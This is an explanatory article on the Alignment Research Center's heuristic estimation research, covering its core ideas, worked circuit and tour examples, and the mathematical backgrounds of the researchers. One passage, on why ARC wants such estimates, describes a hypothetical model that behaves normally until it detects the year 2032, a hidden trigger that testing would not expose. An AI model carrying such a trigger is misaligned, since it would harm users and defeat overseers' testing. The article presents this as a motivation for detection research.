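# The mathematical backgrounds of researchers who work on heuristic estimation

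## What is heuristic estimation, and what mathematics does it call for?

Heuristic estimation is the attempt to predict how a computation behaves on average by reasoning about its structure, instead of running it many times and counting the outcomes. Most of the work has come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. ARC hopes to use such estimates one day to predict how often a neural network would do something disastrous. But the day-to-day problems concern sums, logic circuits, random matrices and probability distributions, and several involve no neural network at all.

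### Estimators and proof verifiers

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a comparison with mathematical proof. A proof verifier is a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof, and accepts the statement if the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid, the program gives no verdict on whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator would take a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and would always return a number, the best guess in light of those arguments. With no arguments it would return a default guess, which further arguments could change. It has to accept a set because no single argument settles the matter. One argument may give a reason for the quantity to be large and another a reason for it to be small, and the estimate should reflect both. Nobody has built a general heuristic estimator.

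ARC's research update on *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* gives the example of estimating the sum of twenty digits, the sixth decimal digit of the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. The sum is not random, but before any digit is computed, the sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. Each computed digit then replaces one of the 4.5s. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for 102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the sum.

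Most interesting quantities involve products, and the default guess for a product is the presumption of independence. If one knows nothing about how X and Y relate, one guesses that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E[X] is the average value of X. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Number theorists have long reasoned this way about questions such as twin primes and Fermat's last theorem, and Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule explicitly. One can revise the guess after finding an argument that X and Y are connected, but the field lacked a rule for making such revisions that was precise enough to program.

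Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate.
3. Proofs count. If someone can prove that X is at least zero, a corresponding argument keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments accompany it.
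4. An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument gives a reason to connect X with Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

The authors knew of no estimator that satisfies all six properties, though each sounds harmless on its own, and two of the six rely on words ("irrelevant", "connect") that have no formal definition. A deliberately bad estimator illustrates the difficulty. Its arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The four products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets the estimate one half. The four estimates total 2, although the products always sum to 1.

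Christiano and colleagues' list of properties omits the tempting requirement that every further argument bring the estimate closer to the truth. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, and start with an estimate of 0 for their sum. If the true values are +1, −1 and −1, the sum is −1, but a correct proof that A = 1 moves the estimate from 0 to 1, further from the answer. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can therefore mislead any estimator of this kind. For certain badly behaved infinite sums, the estimate never settles, and having two opponents argue does not help. Christiano and colleagues thought the difficulty was confined to such cases, but conceded that if it arose for quantities in general, the whole project would be in question.

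### A circuit with three inputs

The paper's test case is the Boolean circuit, a fixed sequence of logical operations on bits. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when each input bit is a fair coin toss. The simplest method is to go through the circuit gate by gate, presuming that the two inputs to every gate are independent. If those inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, the estimated probability that the gate outputs 1 is pq for an AND gate, 1 − (1−p)(1−q) for an OR gate, and p(1−q) + q(1−p) for an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

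Christiano and colleagues apply this to a small circuit with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃. The following wiring reproduces their figures. An XOR gate takes z₁ and z₃, and its output goes to two AND gates. The first AND gate combines it with "z₁ or z₂", and the second combines it with "z₂ or z₃". A final XOR gate takes the outputs of the two AND gates.

| Quantity | Gate-by-gate estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
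| Each OR gate outputs 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Shared XOR gate outputs 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each AND gate outputs 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Both AND gates output 1 | 9/64 | 2/8 |
| Circuit outputs 1 | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The method's estimates are correct until it combines the two AND gates. Each outputs 1 three times in eight, as estimated, but the method treats them as independent. Both take the shared XOR gate as an input, so both are 0 whenever that gate is 0, and they agree much more often than independent gates would. The final gate outputs 1 only when they disagree, so the method estimates its probability of outputting 1 as 30/64, or nearly a half. The true probability is a quarter, because only the inputs 1,0,0 and 0,0,1 produce a 1.

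Here the estimate is easy to correct by tracking the joint behaviour of the two AND gates as well as their separate probabilities. A large circuit has far too many pairs of gates for that, let alone triples, so arguments are needed to identify the correlations that matter. Christiano and colleagues wrote down an estimator that takes advice about which correlations to track, using a method they call cumulant propagation, but its probability estimates were often below 0 or above 1.

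### Why ARC wants such estimates

One can try all eight inputs to a three-bit circuit. For a larger circuit, one can use Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the computation on random inputs and averages the results. Sampling takes little compute, and overlooked correlations can't make it inaccurate, but it fails on rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², for example, takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

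ARC worries about neural networks with failures like this, which almost never appear in testing but are catastrophic when they occur. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of test runs on ordinary present-day inputs would expose this failure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post from November 2025, shows how knowledge of structure could help. Suppose a second program, a "catastrophe detector", flags a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds one time in a million and the three are independent, the detector flags one output in 10¹⁸. Measuring that rate directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. ARC calls the example simplistic, and the saving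 depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

Researchers also use two established approaches, formal verification and interpretability, to try to look beyond test results. In formal verification, they try to prove that a network behaves well, but ARC considers tight proofs about interesting behaviour of large networks out of reach. In interpretability, they look for an explanation of the network that people can understand, but there may not be one. A heuristic argument would not need to be certain, and it could be as large and hard to read as the network, as long as an algorithm could use it. Another hope in the 2022 paper was that such arguments would reveal why a network gives an answer. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face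 because somebody will be smiling, or because somebody will have tampered with the camera.

Christiano describes the programme as a gamble. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The work rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

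### From a general estimator to a contest with sampling

The goal in 2022 was a single estimator for every kind of quantity, and progress toward it was hard to judge. ARC's next attempt, mostly in 2023, added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. ARC formalized this as the condition that the errors should average to zero over a suitable family of quantities. It tried the condition on two problems, the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables and the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and every column). Both attempts ran into barriers even with a few simple arguments, so ARC rejected the definition and left the question open.

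In 2025, the matching sampling principle replaced the search for ideal properties with a comparison between random sampling and mechanistic estimates, which come from analysing how a computation works. A sampler that runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some mechanistic algorithm does at least as well in about the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network that is no longer than roughly the list of the network's weights.

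ARC illustrates why this should be possible with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a naive argument predicts 50%. Sampling detects the gap after about 10,000 runs. Across so many inputs, a gap that size is too large to be chance, so it must have a source. Some gates may share inputs, as in the three-bit circuit, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and their 1,024 possible settings happen to split unevenly. Then there is nothing further to explain, but the explanation can list the ten bits so that the algorithm can check all 1,024 settings. This intuition supports the conjecture but does not prove it in general.

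The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition either. In an overview that ARC published in June 2026, Mike Winer describes ARC's working rule as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose the default guess for each output of a function of n bits is 0, and a hundred inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information returns 100/2ⁿ, because it uses 1 for the hundred examined inputs and keeps the default of 0 for the rest. The rule allows the estimator to pick those inputs at random but not to generalise from them.

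The change also altered the explanation's purpose. A 2026 comment from within ARC, under the post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, contrasts the old and new pictures. In the old one, an argument supported an estimate of one quantity, while the new one has a family of estimators, one for each computing budget. The explanation can be empty for a quantity chosen at random, but a single explanation about as large as a trained network with a trillion parameters should help answer typical questions about that network.

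ARC could now take one kind of computation at a time and check, by proof or experiment, whether its method matched sampling. The first problem was to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the right side of each of several randomly placed planes in high-dimensional space. ARC solved it and extended the method to random logic formulas and to permanents of matrices with random entries of +1 and −1.

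Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. They proved that for networks with fixed depth, sufficient width n and polynomial activation functions (the functions applied between layers), their algorithm reaches the same accuracy as sampling n times faster, provided the target error is small enough. In experiments at width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate setting did worse than sampling.

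The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With as much computation as about 5,700 samples take, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling does worse at that level than guessing zero. However, all of these networks had random weights. Wu and colleagues describe the problem as open for trained networks, which are the ones that could be dangerous.

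### The skills the problems demand

MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, has a listing for prospective fellows, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, that describes mostly theoretical projects: developing estimation algorithms, finding counterexamples to proposed ones, and studying the limits of whole classes of approach. These projects first need the right definition. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could state the answer and the algorithm could copy it. ARC fixed this by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Noticing such a loophole, and closing it without excluding anything the definition should allow, takes a different ability from solving a problem somebody else has stated.

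Once the problem is fixed, researchers design an algorithm and prove bounds on its error and running time. For the random planes, approximating the answer by polynomials had to meet a strict time limit to perform better than sampling. ARC met the limit by writing the polynomials in a different basis, the Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables.

Dependence between random variables causes problems nearly everywhere in heuristic estimation. For example, Christiano and colleagues estimate the total weight of all closed tours that visit every point in a network once. They imagine drawing links at random, and treat the event that every point has exactly one link leading out as independent of the event that every point has exactly one leading in. For some networks with a few very heavy links, the result was worse than the crudest guess, because drawing the same link twice rules out both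 events. Presuming independence only among draws without repeats improves the estimate.

The obvious shortcut of setting unknown covariances to zero can give a negative variance, which is impossible. Suppose five quantities in a row each have variance 1, each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, and nobody has computed the other covariances. Setting those to zero gives the sum of the five quantities with alternating signs a variance of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. A better guess for each missing covariance is the product of the neighbouring covariances between the two quantities, which is 0.81 for quantities two places apart. The variance is then about +1. In 2022 the authors did not know whether this repair extends to an arbitrary pattern of known and missing covariances.

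## Who has done this work, and what were they trained in?

Nine people wrote ARC's three main papers on heuristic estimation, and biographies give a field of training for six. Three studied theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of algorithms and of how much computation problems require. Two studied pure mathematics, and one studied physics. Former staff, interns, visitors and correspondents have also contributed, but ARC usually credits them by name without mentioning what they studied.

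Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, all at ARC, wrote the 2022 paper that introduced heuristic estimators. They wrote *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) with Jacob Hilton of ARC and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. The 2026 paper on random MLPs by Wu and colleagues has four joint first authors, Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Mike Winer and George Robinson, and two joint senior authors, Hilton and Christiano. All six are at ARC, and only Christiano also co-wrote both earlier papers.

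Other names come from acknowledgments and blog posts. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post about a collection of very small trained networks, credits six people as researchers, visitors or collaborators, without specifying who was which.

| Name | Field of training | Role at ARC | Main paper or post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Statistical learning theory (PhD, UC Berkeley) | Founder, 2021; away by April 2024; executive director again in 2026 | Christiano and colleagues, 2022 |
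| Eric Neyman | Theoretical computer science (PhD, Columbia) | Intern, 2022; researcher until at least November 2025 | Christiano and colleagues, 2022 |
| Mark Xu | | At ARC from at least December 2021 to October 2024 | Christiano and colleagues, 2022 |
| Jacob Hilton | Set theory (PhD, Leeds) | At ARC by October 2024; executive director, later head of research; on staff in September 2026 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
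| Andrea Lincoln | | Outside co-author, 2024 | Christiano and colleagues, 2024 |
| Victor Lecomte | Computational complexity (PhD, Stanford) | Researcher by November 2025; on staff in September 2026 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Wilson Wu | No degree field given; earlier research on compact proofs and singular learning theory | Researcher by November 2025; on staff in September 2026 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
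| Mike Winer | Statistical physics | Collaborator in 2025; on staff in September 2026 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
| George Robinson | Algebraic number theory (PhD student, Oxford) | Researcher by November 2025; left by September 2026 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
| David Matolcsi | | Researcher; left by November 2025 | *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* |
| Zihao Chen | | Unspecified, January 2026 | ARC's *AlgZoo* |
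| Jacob Stavrianos | | Unspecified, January 2026 | ARC's *AlgZoo* |
| Jiawei Li | | Unspecified, January 2026 | ARC's *AlgZoo* |
| Michael Sklar | | Unspecified, January 2026 | ARC's *AlgZoo* |
| Ekene Ezeunala | | Unspecified, 2026 | Thanked by Wu and colleagues |
| Gabriel Wu | | Former intern by November 2025 | Undergraduate thesis on estimators |

Where the second column is blank, the paper or post that credits the person gives no field.

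### The computer scientists

Christiano says his Berkeley PhD was in statistical learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a reliable rule from examples. METR's *Paul Christiano* calls it a PhD in computer science from Berkeley's theory group. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began as a project within ARC. This census excludes its evaluation staff because they worked on a different problem.) Both descriptions are reasonable, because learning theory belongs to both statistics and computer science. Before founding ARC, Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and led research there on training AI systems from human preferences.

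Neyman earned a PhD in theoretical computer science at Columbia under Tim Roughgarden, with a thesis called *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Bayesian epistemology is the study of how an ideal reasoner should revise beliefs as evidence comes in. The algorithmic version covers how well one can reason when information, communication or computing time is limited, or when the experts one consults have their own interests.

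For example, suppose two forecasters each put the chance of rain at 60%, and both would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. If they looked at the same weather map, the combined forecast should stay at 60%. If they had separate pieces of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds of rain by 1.5, so the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the forecast rises to about 69%. Someone who has to combine forecasts without knowing whether they rest on the same evidence needs a rule that does reasonably well in either case.

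The experts' own interests include mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people still produce a good result, such as a payment scheme that rewards honest forecasts. As a student, Neyman named it as a specialty within theoretical computer science, though an economist could also name it as a specialty.

Neyman first interned at ARC in 2022 and co-wrote that year's paper before finishing his PhD. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues contains a table comparing heuristic estimators with proof verifiers, adapted from the ninth chapter of Neyman's 2024 thesis. Part of his doctoral research was therefore on heuristic estimation, so he is a poor example of someone who finished training in another field before coming to ARC.

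According to MATS, Lecomte has a PhD from Stanford, where he worked on computational complexity and other parts of theoretical computer science before turning to AI safety. Computational complexity is the study of how much time, memory or other resources any algorithm would need to solve a problem, including algorithms nobody has invented yet.

### The mathematicians, the physicist and Wilson Wu

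Hilton holds a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds. Set theory studies infinite collections and the axioms underlying the rest of mathematics, and it is very different from the numerical estimates in ARC's recent papers. Before joining ARC, Hilton worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), scaling laws (how performance changes with a model's size and training) and interpretability. We therefore can't tell from his case whether a set theorist with no experience of AI would have been useful to ARC.

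Robinson was a PhD student at Oxford before joining ARC, and specialised in algebraic number theory. This field studies whole numbers by placing them inside larger number systems, such as one that also contains the square root of −5. MATS mentions no AI research between Oxford and ARC.

Winer comes from statistical physics, which explains how large numbers of objects that follow simple rules together produce behaviour such as magnetism. He was still a working physicist when he began collaborating with ARC. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (December 2025), an anonymous account of a visit made at Winer's invitation, describes him as a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with an official affiliation to ARC. In the 2026 paper, Winer acknowledges support from the institute and from a US Department of Energy grant.

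Wilson Wu's training is less clear. His biography lists two earlier approaches to interpretability but no degree. In the first, compact proofs, researchers prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, and treat a shorter proof as a sign of better understanding. The second, singular learning theory, uses algebraic geometry to study statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Wu also had partial support from a US National Science Foundation fellowship for graduate students, so he had at least started graduate study, but the acknowledgment of that support doesn't name his subject.

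Wu's singular learning theory and Christiano's statistical learning theory have similar names but use largely different mathematics. Sorting the biographies by keyword would group Wu with Christiano and separate Christiano from Lecomte, even though Christiano and Lecomte both came out of computer science theory groups.

All seven had reached at least graduate study. According to their biographies, Christiano, Hilton and Lecomte completed PhDs. Neyman wrote a thesis, and Winer held a postdoc, which normally requires a doctorate. Robinson's biography mentions his time as a PhD student but not whether he finished, and Wu's mentions no degree. Christiano, Hilton and Wu had worked on AI before ARC. The biographies of Neyman, Robinson and Winer mention only research in their own fields.

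### Changes in ARC's staff

On 20 September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. One other person, Harshita Khera, ran operations.

Christiano had been away for about two years. According to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, he announced ARC in April 2021, and by December he and Xu had published a post inviting researchers to apply. A footnote in the 2024 paper dates his contribution to before April 2024. He then went to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, where NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists him as head of AI safety. While he was there, MATS wrote in *Paul Christiano* that he "previously ran" ARC.

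Hilton was ARC's executive director for at least part of this time. Christiano returned to that post in 2026, and Hilton became vice-president for research. Christiano also advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview dated 16 November, Patel (2026) introduced him as head of ARC and described the board seat as recent.

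Robinson and Neyman are missing from ARC's September list. Wu and colleagues credit both, along with Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Winer and Hilton, with *Competing with sampling*, the November 2025 post that introduced the matching sampling principle. Robinson has certainly left, because MATS describes him as an independent researcher, formerly at ARC, who hopes to lead a group in London working on the same agenda. Neyman has probably left too. His personal page still names ARC as his employer, but the page is undated, whereas ARC's list is dated 20 September 2026.

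Undated copies of ARC's listing on the MATS site also differ. One lists Hilton as executive director, Robinson as an ARC researcher in London and Winer as a "research collaborator". Another lists Hilton as vice-president for research, Robinson as independent and Neyman still as a mentor. A third lists Christiano as executive director and omits Robinson and Neyman. The third matches the September staff list, so it is probably the newest. If so, Robinson left before Neyman, and Winer went from collaborator to full-time researcher in under a year.

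Xu was at ARC in October 2024 but is not on the 2026 list. Matolcsi had left by November 2025, when ARC recommended his posts on obstacles to its agenda and described him as a former researcher. In total, ARC's papers and posts identify nine people as research staff on this problem. Five remained in September 2026, and the four who had left included the only number theorist.

### Interns, visitors and outside collaborators

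ARC's papers and posts often describe what outside contributors did in more detail than who they are. Chen trained and first analysed a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into this network without fully understanding it, and now offers it as a public challenge. Correspondence with Sklar led to a hand-built network for the same task with three numbers, which is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained network it was meant to improve on. Ezeunala worked on the coefficients that Wu and colleagues' algorithm needs to handle GELU, a popular activation function.

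Gabriel Wu (a different person from Wilson Wu) is a former ARC intern. According to ARC, his undergraduate thesis studied estimators that go through a network layer by layer and replace the true distribution at each layer with the best fit from a simpler family. He also worked with Hilton on estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. He was evidently researching heuristic estimation before he finished his first degree, but ARC doesn't give his degree subject where it mentions the thesis.

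*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is an anonymous account by a statistical physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025, the only visitor whose field is clear. ARC gave the physicist small projects suited to a physics background, and the daily work involved arguing over combinatorics problems at a whiteboard. The visit came about because Winer, also a physicist, had met the visitor at a workshop on AI and physics. The group is so small that a few such invitations could noticeably change its mix of fields.

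ARC may come to rely more on outside researchers. In ARC's June 2026 overview, Winer suggests giving different estimation problems to academics who already know a particular kind of function well. One might extend the work on MLPs to transformers (the networks behind current language models), another might study Turing machines, and a third might work on a problem from condensed matter physics. He thinks other parts of the programme are not ready for this. For example, estimating a model's behaviour on real-world data still requires too much background knowledge to hand to an outsider.

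Some researchers outside ARC's circle work on closely related problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a 2025 paper with J. Dunbar about wide random networks and the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture is related to ARC's belief that any behaviour too surprising to be chance must have a structural explanation. Wu and colleagues cite the paper for its study of how covariances shrink as a network gets deeper.

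Methods for passing a distribution through a neural network are also older than ARC. Wu and colleagues trace them to at least a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, which gave formulas for the mean and variance after common activation functions. They also say that a 2022 paper by K. Fischer and colleagues, in the physics journal *Physical Review Research*, takes a very similar approach to theirs. Fischer and colleagues explained how to pass cumulants through an MLP and used the method to train small models to recognise handwritten digits, although their implementation tracked only means and covariances. Other papers on these methods appeared at a computer vision conference. A list of everyone who estimates a network's behaviour analytically would therefore include more physicists and machine learning researchers than ARC's author lists do.

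### How the mix of fields changed

The next table counts the three papers' authors and the September 2026 staff by field. Christiano counts as a theoretical computer scientist, and Wilson Wu is in the last column because his biography gives no degree.

| | Total | Theoretical computer science | Pure mathematics | Physics | No field given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
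| 2024 paper | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 paper | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff, 20 September 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has two theoretical computer scientists: Christiano and Neyman for the first two papers, and Christiano and Lecomte for the third paper and the current staff. The group grew as people from other fields joined. Hilton was the first author known to have trained in pure mathematics, and Robinson and Winer later added number theory and physics.

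Among the interns, visitors and outside co-authors, the anonymous visitor is a physicist, but ARC's papers and posts give no field for Lincoln, Chen, Stavrianos, Li, Sklar, Ezeunala or Gabriel Wu. (Some of the *AlgZoo* contributors may have been staff.) These sources therefore provide almost no evidence about whether visitors come from the same fields as permanent researchers.

Even for the authors, missing backgrounds make it unclear how much computer science's share changed. If Xu and Lincoln both trained in computer science, its share fell from four of five authors in 2024 to two or three of six in 2026. If neither did, the share was two of five in 2024 and may hardly have changed. The number of authors from outside computer science did grow, from at most one in 2022 (Xu, if he was one) to at least three in 2026. Counting Christiano as a statistician would raise these figures to at most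 two and at least four, so the number would still have grown, though the share might not have.

The change in subject may partly explain this. The 2022 and 2024 papers were mainly about what a heuristic estimator should be, while work on the 2026 paper involved designing and testing algorithms for one type of network, so it needed different people. Authorship is also a rough measure of who contributed. Neyman did not co-author the 2026 paper, but its acknowledgments credit him with work that helped inspire it.

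We also can't tell from the mix which backgrounds ARC prefers. Two of the nine authors are pure mathematicians, which could mean that ARC looks for pure mathematicians, or that many apply and few get in. To find out which, we would need to know the fields of the people ARC turned down, but the biographies cover only people it took on.

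## What does theoretical computer science contribute?

ARC took the form of its questions from theoretical computer science. They specify what a program receives, what it must return, how long it may run, and who chooses its inputs. Most of the results about which versions of those questions are hopeless also come from this field.

### Verifiers, advice and budgets

Computer scientists put a type of claim in the class NP if every true claim of that type has a short proof that a fast program can check. "Short" and "fast" mean that length and running time grow like n² or n³, rather than 2ⁿ, with the size n of the claim. For example, a list of variable settings that make a logical formula true proves that the formula can be true. Claims that a circuit outputs 1 on every input seem to fall outside NP. A single input that gives 0 refutes such a claim, but nobody knows a general way to write short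 proofs that no such input exists. Claims with short refutations form the class coNP, and most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ.

ARC's problems also have a fast program and a string of advice supplied from outside. The definitions ignore how hard the advice is to find. Whether a network has a short explanation is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can find it, so Christiano can bet on each separately. Christiano and colleagues present circuit estimation as a generalisation of checking that a formula is always true. They ask how likely the output is to be 1, rather than whether it is always 1.

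Familiarity with pseudorandomness, the study of fixed sequences that can stand in for random ones, helps researchers see why an estimate should not count as mechanistic just because the method uses no random numbers. Computer scientists strongly believe that some complicated fixed lists of inputs work as well as random inputs for every circuit. Running a circuit on such a list and averaging the results would be deterministic, but it would explain no more about the circuit than sampling does.

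Computer scientists also distinguish worst-case problems, where an algorithm has to succeed on every input, from average-case problems, where the inputs come from a stated distribution and the algorithm may fail on a few. The matching sampling principle, which compares methods that use the same amount of computation, combines the two. The algorithm has to work for any trained weights, given advice about them, but its squared error only has to be small on average over random questions about the network.

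### Three estimates of one total

An example from the 2022 paper shows how hard it is to combine arguments. The task is to estimate the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles in a network where each link has a direction and a weight. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed tour that visits every point once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links.

The two networks below are made up for illustration. Each has three points and therefore only two tours, A→B→C→A and A→C→B→A, so the estimates are easy to check.

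| | 6–2 network | 7–1 network |
|---|---|---|
| Links A→B and B→A | 1 each | 1 each |
| Links A→C and B→C | 6 each | 7 each |
| Links C→A and C→B | 2 each | 1 each |
| Naive estimate | 54 | 54 |
| Outgoing-link estimate | 49 | 32 |
| Incoming-link estimate | 27 | 14 |
| Merged estimate | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Merged estimate, allowing for repeated draws | 34.5 | 15.8 |
| True total | 24 | 14 |

The naive estimate gives every link the average weight, which is 3 in both networks, so the two three-link tours total 2 × 3³ = 54. But a tour leaves every point exactly once, so a better estimate multiplies the average weights of the links out of A, B and C. In the 6–2 network these are 3.5, 3.5 and 2, and the estimate is 2 × 3.5 × 3.5 × 2 = 49. A tour also enters every point exactly once, so the same calculation can be done with the incoming links. Their average weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 6, which gives 2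 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 6 = 27.

Both arguments rely on true facts about tours, yet one estimate is nearly twice the other. Christiano and colleagues call combining such arguments one of the core challenges, and their solution is to presume independence again. The outgoing argument multiplies the naive estimate by 49/54, the incoming argument multiplies it by 27/54, and applying both gives 24.5. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of (n−1)! for n points, which would give the wrong total even when all the weights are equal.)

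The merged estimate is almost exactly right for the 6–2 network, but for the 7–1 network the incoming estimate is already exact and merging makes it less accurate. Both arguments partly rely on the same feature, the heavy links into C and the light links out of it, so multiplying the corrections counts that feature twice.

The paper's remedy for repeated draws brings the 7–1 estimate back up to 15.8, but it also moves the 6–2 estimate from 24.5 to 34.5, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues found that the remedy typically improves on both one-sided estimates, and these results from two tiny networks don't contradict that. Still, although every step here is reasonable, the procedure includes no way to tell when to stop.

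Listing all the tours is impractical, because a network with 20 points can have about 10¹⁷ of them. Deciding whether any tour has non-zero weight is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If weights can be negative, even finding the sign of the total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

This hardness also indicates where an estimator will do badly. Christiano and colleagues handle negative weights by estimating the totals for positive and negative tours separately and subtracting. If the positive tours total 1,000,000 and the negative ones 999,000, the answer is 1,000, but a 1% error in either total is about 10,000.

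The 2024 paper on iterated expectations seeks a general standard for such revisions. Besides requiring that errors average to zero, it considers two other ways to make an estimator's errors unpredictable. One is iterated estimation, which requires the best guess of a future estimate to be the current estimate. In the earlier example of twenty digits, computing the first digit will change the estimated sum to 85.5 plus that digit. The guess for the digit is 4.5, so the guess for the future estimate is 90, the same as the current estimate.

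The other, error orthogonality, is that the errors should be uncorrelated with the estimates. Suppose an estimator is 10 too high whenever its estimate is large and 10 too low whenever its estimate is small. Its errors might average to zero, but anyone who noticed the pattern could correct them. The authors found both conditions appealing but hard to check for a particular estimator, so they fell back on zero average error.

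### Does every outrageous coincidence have an explanation?

Merging arguments is only useful if good arguments exist. ARC believes they do, and in 2025 Neyman stated this belief as a falsifiable conjecture. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases would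 be about 1,024. The probability of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have the property, for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is always a reason of some kind, and that a fast program can check it. More exactly, some polynomial-time verifier takes a circuit and an advice string, and meets two conditions:

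- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Neyman explains how ARC arrived at this wording. The first version asked for a property of ordinary circuits, that they output 1 on every input. It failed because many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising, and because a verifier could succeed without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC then considered circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, since an all-zero output could exist and still be too rare to find, but the random circuits still didn't behave randomly. ARC solved this problem by switching to reversible circuits.

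The figure of 99% matters too. Given any ordinary circuit, one can build a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when the original never outputs 1. The new circuit copies its first n bits, x, and flips its last n bits only if the original outputs 0 on x. Checking P with certainty is therefore as hard as any problem in coNP, and if the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

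A verifier must also be allowed some false positives. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. It then has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%, so the verifier has to accept many such circuits that lack the property.

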